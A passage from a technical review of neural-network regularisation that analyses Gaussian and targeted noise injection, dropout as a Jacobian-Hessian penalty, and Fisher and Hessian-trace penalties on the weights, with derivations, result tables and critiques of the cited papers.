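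The theory is less conclusive than the paper suggests. α-stable noise has infinite variance whenever α is below 2, but the paper's theorem implies that the gradient fluctuations have finite variance. Also, the main result on bias is an upper bound that grows as the tails become heavier, which does not prove that the bias itself grows.

The experiments are more persuasive. Camuto and colleagues averaged the noisy loss over M independent draws at each step, which keeps the explicit effect the same and shrinks the implicit one. On the sine-wave task, networks with M = 16 reached a lower training loss than networks with M = 1. When they added α-stable noise, fitted to the real fluctuations, to the gradients of the M = 16 networks, training followed the same path as with M = 1. Gaussian noise fitted in the same way degraded training less.

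On SVHN, raising the variance of the injected noise made the gradient fluctuations heavier-tailed and more skewed, and larger values of M then began to give a lower test loss. Small convolutional networks trained with R on SVHN and CIFAR-10 also did consistently better on held-out data than those trained with noise of variance 0.1. This second comparison is harder to interpret, because switching from noise to R removes the higher-order terms as well as the fluctuations. Varying M separates the two, and it supports the authors' conclusion that the fluctuations hurt in these networks. (Averaging over 16 draws takes about 16 times as much computation, though.)

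### Shortcut Invariance: noise in chosen directions

The noise discussed so far has the same variance in every direction within a layer. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) instead concentrate the noise on features they suspect are shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if every waterbird in a set of bird photographs appears over water, the background is a shortcut.

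The encoder of a β-VAE first turns each image into a latent vector z. A β-VAE is an auto-encoder that is trained to put separate factors of variation into separate coordinates and to keep each coordinate close to a standard normal distribution. The method then computes v_j, the absolute correlation between coordinate j and the label, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation αv_j to that coordinate. The encoder and classifier train together on the auto-encoder's loss, the cross-entropy at the noisy vector, and a consistency term, the squared distance between the logits with and without noise.

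The second-order expansion of the two classifier terms gives

ℓ + α² Σ_j v_j² [J_jᵀ(½H + I)J_j + ½ Σ_c g_c ∂²f_c/∂z_j²]

where J_j is the column of the Jacobian for coordinate j. The noisy cross-entropy contributes ½H and the consistency term contributes the identity. Since no eigenvalue of H exceeds ½, the identity supplies at least 80% of the weight in every output direction. This makes the method mostly a Jacobian penalty on the logits, with the Jacobian-Hessian trace as a small addition.

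An experiment on coloured MNIST digits agrees with this. Without the consistency term, the method did no better than ordinary training, even with the noise. Equal noise in every coordinate did not help either.

The expansion assumes a smooth function, and Pal and colleagues use GELU units in the classifier. They argue that with ReLU the curvature term would be zero almost everywhere, which would undermine the targeting. This argument is weak because the Jacobian term would still include the weights v_j², and they themselves note that a locally linear classifier leaves a purely targeted Jacobian penalty. The curvature term can also be negative, so it is unclear whether keeping it helps. They do not compare GELU with ReLU.

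The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer holds. For CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Waterbirds, the table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and shortcut. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and Chroma-VAE is designed to isolate the shortcut in part of the latent vector and discard it.

| Test | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Chroma-VAE | Shortcut Invariance |
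| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured MNIST, colour always matched the label in training | 0.0% | 0.0% | not given | 70.3% |
| CelebA, blond hair (shortcut: gender) | 27.51% | 26.25% | 54.40% | 58.88% |
| CelebA, attractiveness (shortcut: smiling) | 15.29% | 20.91% | 53.10% | 60.95% |
| Waterbirds, from pixels | 23.85% | 18.75% | 11.21% | 31.04% |
| Waterbirds, pre-trained encoder | 72.6% | 86.7% | not given | 87.3% |
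| Camelyon17, tumour images from new hospitals | 81.63% | 81.78% | 74.45% | 83.26% |

The first four rows are the hardest setting because the training data contained no examples that contradict the shortcut. Reweighting can do little without such examples, but targeted noise helped a great deal on the digits and on CelebA. On Waterbirds from pixels, accuracy on the worst group was still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the background, which is hard to confine to a few coordinates. The gain on Camelyon17 is smaller than the method's spread between runs (2.13 points).

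The method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than any coordinate carrying a genuine feature. Coloured MNIST fits this assumption well because colour is mainly in one coordinate, while the digit's shape is spread over several. A genuine feature in a single coordinate would receive the same strong noise. When colour carried no information, the method reached 68.8% accuracy on ordinary test data, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training.

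It also failed on coloured MNIST when β, the strength of the pull towards a standard normal distribution, was small. Pal and colleagues conclude that the coordinates must be well separated. The rescaling problem from the two-layer example may be a second reason. A small β only weakly penalises large coordinates, so the encoder can stretch the colour coordinate until the noise no longer matters.

Training needs no shortcut labels, but in the experiments with pre-trained encoders, models were selected by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing the groups for CelebA and Waterbirds.

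## Dropout as a Jacobian-Hessian penalty: Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020

Dropout also injects noise into a network, but the noise on each activation is proportional to the activation itself. Wei and colleagues expanded dropout's effect on the loss in the same way as for Gaussian noise and obtained a weighted Jacobian-Hessian trace at every layer with dropout. They trained language models with this penalty in place of dropout. The penalty gave most of dropout's benefit, and on small datasets adding the right noise to the gradients gave the rest. Replacing the loss Hessian with the identity removed about two-thirds of the penalty's benefit.

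### From random zeros to a penalty

Dropout with rate q sets each activation h_j to zero with probability q. Otherwise it divides the activation by 1 − q, so that the average stays the same. Equivalently, it multiplies h_j by 1 + η_j, where

η_j = −1 with probability q, and q/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q

This η_j has mean zero and variance q/(1 − q). Wei and colleagues print the second value of η_j as q/(q − 1), which has the wrong sign and would give a mean of −2q. *UniDrop* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeats the derivation with the correct sign.

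The noise on h_j therefore has variance h_j² q/(1 − q). At q = 0.5, its standard deviation equals the size of the activation. Because the noise scales with the activation, dropout avoids the rescaling problem that affects Gaussian noise of a fixed size. If a hidden activation becomes ten times larger and the next weight ten times smaller, the dropout noise also grows tenfold, so its effect on the output stays the same.

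To second order, dropout at one layer changes the expected loss to

E ℓ ≈ ℓ(h) + q/(2(1 − q)) · Σ_j h_j² ∂²ℓ/∂h_j²

As with Gaussian noise, the linear term averages to zero, and independence between units leaves only the diagonal second derivatives. These again split into JᵀHJ and the curvature of the later layers weighted by the errors g, with J now running from the hidden layer to the logits. Wei and colleagues drop the curvature part and the constant factor, and add up the layers, whose cross terms cancel because the masks are independent:

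R = Σ_i ⟨J_iᵀHJ_i, diag(h_i²)⟩

The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries, so R is the Jacobian-Hessian trace for each hidden layer, with each unit's contribution multiplied by its squared activation.

In the running example with J = diag(2, 1) and p = (0.9, 0.1), suppose the two inputs are hidden activations with values 1 and 3. The diagonal of JᵀHJ is (0.36, 0.09), so R = 1 × 0.36 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.17. The second unit contributes more than twice as much as the first, although its entry in J is half as large. At q = 0.4 the constant factor is 1/3, so the predicted rise in the loss is 0.39. If the logits are linear in these activations, the true rise, averaged over the four possible masks, is 0.44.

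Wei and colleagues argue that a second-order expansion can work in a real network, even though setting an activation to zero is not a small perturbation, because the next layer averages much of the noise away. If 1,000 units each contribute 1 to a sum, dropout at q = 0.5 leaves the sum at 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. This argument holds only if most contributions have the same sign. If they largely cancel, the noise can be larger than the sum.

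They also checked the approximation on a trained language model with dropout at 0.5 in its hidden layers. Dropout raised the training loss by 0.053 on average, and the approximation underestimated this increase by 0.009, or 17%. This is good agreement for such large noise, although errors of opposite sign on different examples may have cancelled in the average.

### What the loss Hessian emphasises

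A language model predicts the next word, so it has one class for every word in its vocabulary. Because the diagonal entries of H are p_k(1 − p_k), R puts most of its weight on words whose predicted probability is not close to 0 or 1. A word with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with probability 0.0001 gets about 0.0001.

The difference from plain Jacobian regularisation is large when there are many classes. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the model divides its probability equally among five of them. The entries of H for the other 9,995 words are zero, so R does not depend on how their logits change. With the identity in place of H, every word's logit has equal weight, so 99.95% of the total weight falls on words to which the model gives zero probability.

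### Estimating the trace

Computing R exactly would take a backward pass for every word in the vocabulary. Wei and colleagues avoid this with the identity from the first section: if one draws a label from the model's own probabilities, the average of ggᵀ is H. For each training example, the program

1. draws a word ŷ from p,
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every hidden layer, as if ŷ were the correct word,
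3. squares each entry of these gradients, multiplies it by the squared activation, and adds up the results.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the layers, and the estimate is correct on average. Using eight samples instead of one lowered perplexity only slightly on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, from 84.52 to 84.27 (lower is better).

The gradient of this estimate with respect to the weights is biased, because the program does not differentiate through the probabilities used to sample ŷ. Wei and colleagues say the bias does not appear to matter in practice. It may even help. With ŷ fixed, the part of the gradient from changes in g is proportional to g, so it averages to zero over the sampled labels. The remaining part is, on average, the gradient of R with H held constant.

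The penalty that Wei and colleagues trained with therefore gives the optimiser no incentive to shrink H by making the model more confident. The exact trace does give that incentive, and for the two-class linear classifier in the previous section, it encouraged extra confidence above about 92%.

### Separating the average effect from the noise

R describes dropout's explicit effect, the change in the expected loss. Each training step uses only one random mask per example, so the fluctuations in the gradient can also have an implicit effect.

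To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over k independent dropout masks at each step, as Camuto and colleagues later did with Gaussian noise. This divides the covariance of the gradient noise from dropout by k. If only the expected objective mattered, k would make little difference to the final model.

They tested this with LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words, using Penn Treebank (about 888,000 words) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million words of Wikipedia text). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per word. A perplexity of 100 gives the same loss as choosing among 100 equally likely words. The table gives each method's best perplexity on validation data.

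| Training | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Dropout, one mask (standard) | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Dropout, average of 8 masks | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Dropout, average of 32 masks | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Average of 8 masks, derived noise added | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Penalty R alone | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Penalty R and derived noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |

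Averaging over more dropout masks made the models worse. Averaging over 32 removed almost all the noise, but dropout still kept about two-thirds of its improvement over no regularisation on Penn Treebank and 87% on WikiText-2, so only the rest of the improvement depended on the noise.

Wei and colleagues confirmed this by adding the noise back. They took the difference between the gradients for two further masks, which has mean zero, and scaled it so that the total covariance matched that of standard dropout. With this noise added, training with four masks performed as well as standard dropout on both datasets. The noise does not change the expected objective, so this is strong evidence that the fluctuations themselves helped.

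They then derived a simpler form of the noise. The linear term of the expansion averages to zero and so does not appear in R, but it still varies from one mask to the next. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

ξ = ∇_W Σ_i (J_iᵀg) · (η_i ⊙ h_i)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the experiments, random signs with the same variance replaced the dropout values. Adding ξ to the average of eight masks brought the perplexity to within one point of standard dropout on both datasets.

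It is less clear why the noise helps. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that noise drives training towards solutions where the noise is weak, but they leave the question open. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derive a regularisation effect mainly for dropout in the last hidden layer. In their experiments, dropout led to flatter minima than ordinary gradient descent, and the input weights of the hidden units gathered around a few directions, which makes the network simpler. But gradient noise does not help in every setting. In the experiments with Gaussian noise described in the previous section, the gradient fluctuations made small image classifiers worse.

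### Replacing dropout

On Penn Treebank, the penalty alone reached a perplexity of 84.52, far better than tuned weight decay but much worse than dropout's 73.76. Adding the derived noise lowered it to 72.99, so the two terms together can replace dropout in this setting.

R and the added noise may not reproduce dropout's effects exactly, since they gave better results than dropout. In theory, R should have nearly the same effect as dropout averaged over 32 masks, but it did better by 4.6 points on Penn Treebank and 5.8 on WikiText-2. With the noise added, it beat standard dropout by 6.4 points on WikiText-2.

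One reason may be the strength of the penalty. Wei and colleagues set its coefficient to 2/3, without tuning, to match dropout at q = 0.4. But 2/3 is q/(1 − q), which is twice what the expansion gives. The stronger penalty may have compensated for the terms that the expansion leaves out, or it may have been a better choice anyway. The dropout baseline may also not have been the best version of dropout, since it used a fixed rate of 0.4 and also set some weights to zero at random.

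Training with the penalty was about three times as slow as training with dropout, and using the penalty and noise together made each iteration seven to eight times as slow. The models needed fewer iterations to improve, but dropout takes almost no extra computation, so the penalty is mainly useful for explaining dropout.

### The identity in place of the loss Hessian

The most relevant comparison for Jacobian regularisation replaces H in R with the identity, leaving a squared Frobenius norm of the hidden-layer Jacobians, weighted only by the activations. After thorough tuning of its strength, this penalty's best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.76 (Wei and colleagues mistakenly call it an accuracy). This is 3.3 points better than weight decay and 24 points worse than R. On this task, penalising how far the logits move helps little more than weight decay unless the penalty also accounts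 for which logits matter.

A second variant replaces H with ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss for the true next word. This gives the input-gradient penalty, applied to the hidden layers.

| Weighting of the logits | Penalty alone | With derived noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity (tuned) | 108.76 | not given |
| ggᵀ, true next word (tuned) | 84.06 | 79.54 |
| H (not tuned) | 84.52 | 72.99 |

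Without noise, ggᵀ worked as well as H. With noise it was 6.6 points worse, even after tuning.

When the model confidently predicts the correct word, ggᵀ shrinks much faster than H, as the two-class table in the first section shows. Wei and colleagues are therefore wrong to justify this variant by saying that ggᵀ approaches H in that case. The two agree on average only if the true words occur with the probabilities the model predicts. This is more plausible for text than for images, since the next word is often truly uncertain, but it fails once a model starts to memorise its training data.

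The good result for ggᵀ still helps to interpret the first comparison. The diagonal entries of ggᵀ are p_k² for the wrong words and (1 − p_y)² for the correct one. Like the other successful weighting, and unlike the identity, it therefore gives almost no weight to implausible wrong words. This property probably matters most, and the precise factor p_k(1 − p_k) may matter less, at least without noise.

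The result for the identity comes from one architecture on one small dataset. The two penalties also use different estimators. The estimator for H draws a label from the model, while the one for the identity perturbs the activations with random signs. Wei and colleagues do not report how noisy the identity estimate was, so noise may explain part of the difference, though probably not 24 points.

The experiment also does not show that H improves Jacobian penalties in general. Varga and colleagues found a slight advantage for the unweighted logit Jacobian on MNIST, which has only ten classes and on which networks become very confident. With so few classes, the identity puts much less of its weight on implausible answers, and when predictions are confident, H removes most of the penalty. Language models have thousands of classes and their predictions are often uncertain, so both differences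 favour H.

### A bound for linear models

Wei and colleagues also support the role of the loss derivatives with a generalisation bound. Their Theorem 4.1 covers linear classifiers with logits Wx. Let ℓ̄ be the cross-entropy loss capped at B, let A be a limit on the sum of the lengths of the rows of W, and define two averages over the n training examples:

- μ is the average length of the loss gradient g.
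- ν is the average trace of H, which is Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

With high probability, up to constants,

E[ℓ̄] − 1.01 · (average of ℓ̄ on the training set) ≲ (Aμ)^(2/3)(θB)^(1/3)/n^(1/3) + A√(Bνθ)/√n + BA²θ/(n(1 + log²(BA²θ/(νn)))) + ζ

Here θ is log³(nK) times the largest squared input length, and ζ is a small remainder. If the model fits the training data confidently, μ and ν are close to zero and the first two terms nearly vanish, even if the weights are large. The third term also shrinks as ν falls, but only through a logarithm. Earlier bounds for this setting grow with the size of the weights relative to √n.

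The theorem is only loosely connected to the penalty. Its bound contains the trace of H alone, whereas R weights the Jacobian by H. The size of W enters the bound separately, through A. A model can lower ν just by becoming more confident, which the penalty as trained does not encourage. The theorem also does not cover hidden layers or dropout noise.

The bound is also uninformative for a large vocabulary. With a million examples, 10,000 classes, and every input and every row of W of length 1, A is 10,000 and θ is about 12,200. For B = 10 and ν = 0.9, the third term is then about 4,500 times B, although the capped loss cannot exceed B. The ablation is much better evidence for the weighting than this bound is.

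### Larger datasets and later substitutes

Wei and colleagues repeated part of the study on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words. They used Transformer-XL, a transformer that can draw on earlier segments of a text, with a dropout rate of 0.1.

| Training on WikiText-103 | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 29.45 |
| Dropout, one mask | 23.39 |
| Dropout, average of 2 masks | 23.13 |
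| Dropout, average of 4 masks | 23.14 |
| Penalty R alone | 24.12 |

The penalty alone achieved 88% of dropout's improvement. The noise no longer helped, and averaging over masks was slightly better than using one. The difference was clearer for a recurrent network on the same data, which improved from 34.24 with one mask to 32.74 with four. When Wei, Kakade and Ma trained Transformer-XL on a fifth of the data, four masks did worse than one (47.40 against 46.05). This supports their view that the implicit effect depends on the amount of data. The lower dropout rate, which makes the noise variance six times smaller, may also contribute to the contrast with Penn Treebank.

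Later work on penalties of this kind either leaves out the loss Hessian or does not test it separately. Wu and colleagues use the expansion to argue that dropping single activations, whole layers and input words penalises different second derivatives, so the three should work well together. On eight small translation tasks, each with fewer than 200,000 sentence pairs, combining them raised the average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 33.25 to 34.77. Adding dropout on single activations at four more places raised the score by 0.99 points on its own, even though the baseline already used dropout at 0.3. These results show how much dropout can help on small datasets, but they do not test the expansion, because Wu and colleagues never trained with the penalty itself.

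*Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) replaces dropout in transformers with fixed penalties. Each penalty is meant to equal the average squared change that dropout causes in a layer's output or in the attention scores. Dropout removes a single activation with probability q and two different activations with probability q², but the derivation mistakenly uses q² for both. As printed, the penalty reduces to q²/2 times the squared size of the layer's output or of the attention scores. It therefore discourages large outputs but lacks the separate weight on each squared activation.

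Even so, it worked about as well as dropout on most tasks. The best version reached 86.38% on CIFAR-10, against 85.45% for the best form of dropout, and it was slightly ahead on video and audio data. On CIFAR-100 it was behind, at 56.81% against 59.11%. Every network in these comparisons had dropout or a substitute in its feed-forward layers, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed.

### Dropout in current language models

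Developers of large language models have largely stopped using dropout in pretraining. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. The original dropout rate was 0.5, influential language models of 2019 and 2020 such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and the reports on recent open models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout.

The main reason is that these models usually see each text only once. Every batch is then new data, so gradient descent on the ordinary loss already moves the model, on average, towards a lower expected loss on unseen text. Dropout therefore has little overfitting to prevent, but its explicit penalty still moves the model away from the best predictions.

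Liu and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, for a single pass. The models without dropout had the lowest loss, did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and were slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than using none. On the larger Pythia model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. They trained that model with only four sequences per batch, so its gradients were already very noisy. Dropout might do less harm with the much larger batches used in commercial training.

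They kept dropout for fine-tuning, where the model went through a small labelled dataset two or three times. Repeating data makes overfitting possible again, and this can also happen in pretraining when text is scarce.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, the model overfitted and averaged 46.83% accuracy on six tasks. Raising the weight decay to 0.5 increased the average to 49.95%, and adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers increased it to 51.30%. Nearly half of the gain from dropout came from one task, predicting the last word of a passage. A dropout rate of 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but had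 little effect on task accuracy.

A low dropout rate does not always provide enough regularisation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used dropout at 0.1 in all their runs, with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and at most 400 million unique tokens of training data. With 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, a model with 257 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.88. Increasing the weight decay to 1.6 and retuning the learning rate and number of passes over the data lowered the loss to 3.42. Adding a loss on randomly masked text lowered it slightly further, to 3.40. They did not vary the dropout rate, so the experiment does not show how much dropout contributed.

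The large benefit from weight decay contrasts with the LSTM results, where even tuned weight decay did far worse than dropout. Wei and colleagues concluded from those results that weight decay does not work for language modelling. That conclusion evidently does not extend to current transformers, which also use a different optimiser and apply weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tried the Jacobian-Hessian penalty. Repeated training on limited text would be a good setting to test it, because overfitting is severe there and a threefold increase in computation may be acceptable when data are the limiting factor.

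## The same trace taken over the weights: Dauphin and colleagues, 2024

The Jacobian-Hessian trace has so far measured sensitivity to inputs or hidden activations. If we replace J with the parameter Jacobian J_θ (the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights θ), the same formula measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Researchers have long hypothesised that flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, generalise better. In *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) found that penalising this trace made an ImageNet classifier 1.6 points more accurate. Adding random noise to the weights or penalising the full curvature hardly helped.

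### Two parts of the weight Hessian

The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights split in the same way as those with respect to the input:

∇²_θℓ = J_θᵀHJ_θ + Σ_k g_k ∇²_θf_k

The product J_θᵀHJ_θ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the curvature the loss would have if the network were linear in its weights. Dauphin and colleagues call the sum, which makes up the rest of the loss's curvature, the nonlinear modelling error. Like its counterpart in input space, it can have either sign and is zero where the model fits the labels exactly.

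For a ReLU network, that counterpart is zero almost everywhere, but the nonlinear modelling error is not, because the network multiplies weights from different layers. For f = w₂ max(0, w₁x), the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂w₁∂w₂ equals x whenever the unit is on. The second derivative with respect to any single weight is still zero, so the nonlinear modelling error of a plain ReLU network has a zero diagonal and therefore zero trace. This no longer holds with batch normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the weights.

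Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the expected loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the two traces. Researchers usually drop the nonlinear modelling error from this sum, following Bishop's argument for input noise, and Dauphin and colleagues tested whether that is safe.

### Three penalties compared

They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet for 300 epochs and a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, five times per setting, and compared three regularisers:

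- **Weight noise** perturbs the weights at each step, so it includes both traces and all higher-order terms.
- **The Hessian-trace penalty** keeps both traces and drops the higher-order terms. It estimates their sum as εᵀ(∇²_θℓ)ε, where ε is a vector of standard normal numbers.
- **The Gauss-Newton trace penalty** leaves out the nonlinear modelling error. It uses Wei and colleagues' estimator, the squared gradient of the loss for a label drawn from the model's own probabilities.

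Without regularisation, the ImageNet network reached 76.8% with either ReLU or GELU units. The Gauss-Newton penalty added 1.6 points, and its gain was consistently larger than those of the other two methods, which improved accuracy little. The higher-order terms cannot be the main reason why weight noise does badly, because the Hessian-trace penalty lacks them and did badly too. (The paper's expansion omits the factor ½, so at the same σ² its trace penalties are twice as strong as the effect of the noise they are meant to isolate. The comparison covers a range of σ², so this probably matters little.)

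Dauphin and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear modelling error is useful in the weight updates but harmful in the objective. To see how it enters the updates, take the gradient of the Gauss-Newton estimate with the sampled label held fixed:

∇_θ‖J_θᵀg‖² = 2(∇²_θℓ)J_θᵀg

The part from changes in g (here the Gauss-Newton part) cancels on average, as it does in Wei and colleagues' penalty, leaving only the nonlinear modelling error for the sampled label. This matrix contains information about how the Jacobian would change if the weights moved, for instance if a unit switched on. Dauphin and colleagues argue that a penalty that shrinks the matrix also shrinks its useful effect on learning.

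The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. In a plain ReLU network, the Hessian trace and the Gauss-Newton trace are equal. Both networks here use batch normalisation, so the traces differ, but perhaps not by much. Noise could also account for part of the result. The variance of εᵀAε is 2‖A‖_F², so the off-diagonal entries of the nonlinear modelling error add to the variance but not to the trace. Using two draws instead of one made no difference, but this reduces the standard deviation by only 29%.

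The Hessian-trace penalty also pushes the model to shrink H by becoming more confident, which the Gauss-Newton penalty as trained does not do. Dauphin and colleagues got similar results when they passed approximate gradients through the sampling step, but the approximation may not restore this effect.

### Changing only the second derivative

Dauphin and colleagues have stronger evidence that the nonlinear modelling error helps in the updates. They trained networks with ReLU or GELU units, adding to the loss a penalty ρ‖∇_θℓ‖ on its gradient with respect to the weights. Accuracy rose with ρ up to 0.1 for GELU and fell for ReLU over a similar range.

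They then edited the second derivatives used by automatic differentiation. In an "augmented" ReLU, they kept the usual function and first derivative but replaced the second derivative with a smooth bump around zero. In a "diminished" GELU, they set the second derivative to zero. On ImageNet, the augmented ReLU nearly matched GELU, and the diminished GELU did about as badly as ReLU. Since each edited unit computes the same output as the original, the difference in performance must come from the second derivatives in the weight updates.

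This also supports Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' explanation of why their input-gradient penalty worked much better with smooth units, although Dauphin and colleagues tested only gradients with respect to the weights.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a widely used method from 2020, worked with both activation functions. It takes a small step of length ρ that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. To first order, this is equivalent to adding the penalty ρ‖∇_θℓ‖ to the loss. But because the step has a finite length, it can move a ReLU unit across its corner, so SAM does not need the second derivative.

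### The Fisher penalty

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, had already penalised the same trace under another name. Under cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton trace averaged over the training inputs is the trace of the Fisher information matrix for the weights. They noticed that it rises sharply in the first few epochs if the learning rate is too small, and that such networks overfit. Their Fisher penalty is

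α‖(1/B) Σ_i ∇_θℓ(x_i, ŷ_i)‖²

for a batch of B examples, with each label ŷ_i drawn from the model's probabilities. This is the squared length of an average gradient, while the trace is an average of squared lengths. They justify the substitution by observing that the two are strongly correlated during training. In fact there is an exact relation. The sampled labels are independent and each gradient averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the expected value is the trace divided by B. To save computation, they recomputed the penalty's gradient only every ten steps.

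In the main experiment, the learning rate was 10 to 30 times too small. Without a penalty, this lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The table compares the Fisher penalty with versions of it that use uniformly random labels or the true labels, and with the input-gradient penalty.

| Data and network | Best learning rate, no penalty | Fisher | Random labels | True labels | Input gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
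| TinyImageNet, wide ResNet, augmented | 54.67% | 56.73% | 55.41% | 56.44% | 52.79% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66.09% | 66.41% | 66.39% | 64.42% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 45.86% | 49.87% | 48.26% | 47.35% | 45.26% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 53.96% | 57.05% | 58.15% | 57.68% | 58.68% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 76.94% | 79.66% | 79.76% | 75.73% | 75.68% |

Training at the slow learning rate with the Fisher penalty gave better results than training at the best learning rate without it. The Fisher penalty also did better than the input-gradient penalty by 3.9 to 4.6 points in four of the five settings, and worse by 1.6 points in the other.

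Uniformly random labels worked almost as well as sampled ones. With them, the expected penalty weights all classes equally, ignores changes common to all logits, and adds a term that vanishes if the model gives every class the same probability. Weighting by H therefore helped little here, unlike in Wei and colleagues' language model. The difference is probably due to the number of classes, which is only 10 to 200 in these tasks.

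With the best learning rate and data augmentation, the Fisher penalty helped in four of five settings. The largest gains were 5.3 points each, on TinyImageNet and with VGG-11 on CIFAR-100. DenseNet lost 0.2 points. The penalty had to start early in training to close the gap caused by a low learning rate. It also improved generalisation when some labels were wrong, because it slowed learning on mislabelled examples more than on clean ones.

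### A penalty on the full Hessian trace

Liu, Yu and Lin (2023), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*, penalise both parts of the weight Hessian. They motivate this with Wei and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers, but the Hessian in that bound contains second derivatives with respect to the logits, not the weights. For a linear classifier f = Wx the two are closely related, since the trace of the weight Hessian is

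‖x‖² Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

No such formula holds for a deep network. Liu and colleagues argue that each layer is linear apart from its activation function. This is a reason to try the penalty on deep networks, but it does not extend the theorem to them.

Dauphin and colleagues estimate the trace with random signs. A faster version uses a random subset of the weights, and training with it takes 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as the baseline. The accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.00% to 95.37% with the fastest version and to 95.59% with all the weights. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, reached 95.39%.

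On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised the accuracy of a 28-layer wide ResNet from 74.61% to 80.31%. Label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability to the wrong classes, reached 79.38%. The baseline looks weak, however, because Wei and Ma reported a best validation accuracy of 81.15% for a 28-layer wide ResNet without their method. On WikiText-2, the penalty lowered the test perplexity of an LSTM that already used dropout from 95.65 to 94.86.

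Jacobian regularisation scored 89.23% in the CIFAR-10 experiment, well below the baseline. Liu and colleagues ran it with λ = 0.01, the MNIST value, which had already lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Hoffman and colleagues. For their own penalty, they tried four strengths. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned Jacobian penalty would perform.

Dauphin and colleagues saw little benefit from the same trace, which is hard to reconcile with the gains. Random signs give a less noisy estimate of the trace than normally distributed numbers, because they make the diagonal terms exact, but nobody has tested whether this explains the disagreement.

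### From weights to inputs

A network multiplies its input by the first layer's weights before doing anything else, and this ties the two Jacobians together. Write z = Wx for the output of that multiplication and D for the matrix of derivatives ∂f/∂z. By the chain rule,

J = DW and ∂f_k/∂W_ab = D_ka x_b

Squaring and summing the derivatives on the right gives ‖∂f/∂W‖_F = ‖D‖_F‖x‖. Since multiplying by W can stretch the rows of D by at most ‖W‖₂,

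‖J‖_F ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖D‖_F = ‖W‖₂ ‖∂f/∂W‖_F / ‖x‖

If small changes to the first layer barely move the logits, then small changes to the input barely move them either, as long as W is not too large and x is not too small. The same steps with H between the Jacobians show that the input Jacobian-Hessian trace is at most ‖W‖₂²/‖x‖² times the first layer's share of the Gauss-Newton trace.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the inequality to explain why flat minima might generalise. With half the squared error as the loss, H is the identity, and if the network fits every training example, the nonlinear modelling error is zero. The trace of the weight Hessian is then the average of ‖∇_θf‖², so by the inequality a flat minimum limits the average squared input gradient. Under cross-entropy, the trace can also be small because the model is confident,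 and confidence does not limit the logit Jacobian.

Dauphin and colleagues extend this beyond the training points by treating a change in the input as a change in the weights. Moving the input from x to x + δ has the same effect on z as changing the first layer from W to W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖². If the derivatives with respect to the weights stay moderate under weight changes of that size, the input gradient stays moderate around x. This addresses the objection that a network could be flat at each training point and steep everywhere else, but it assumes smoothness over a neighbourhood in weight space.

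Convolutional layers are a problem for the derivation, although Ma and Ying include them in their framework. A convolution uses the same weight w at several positions, and their contributions to the derivative with respect to w can cancel. If f = wx₁ − wx₂ and x₁ = x₂, that derivative is zero, but the input gradient is (w, −w).

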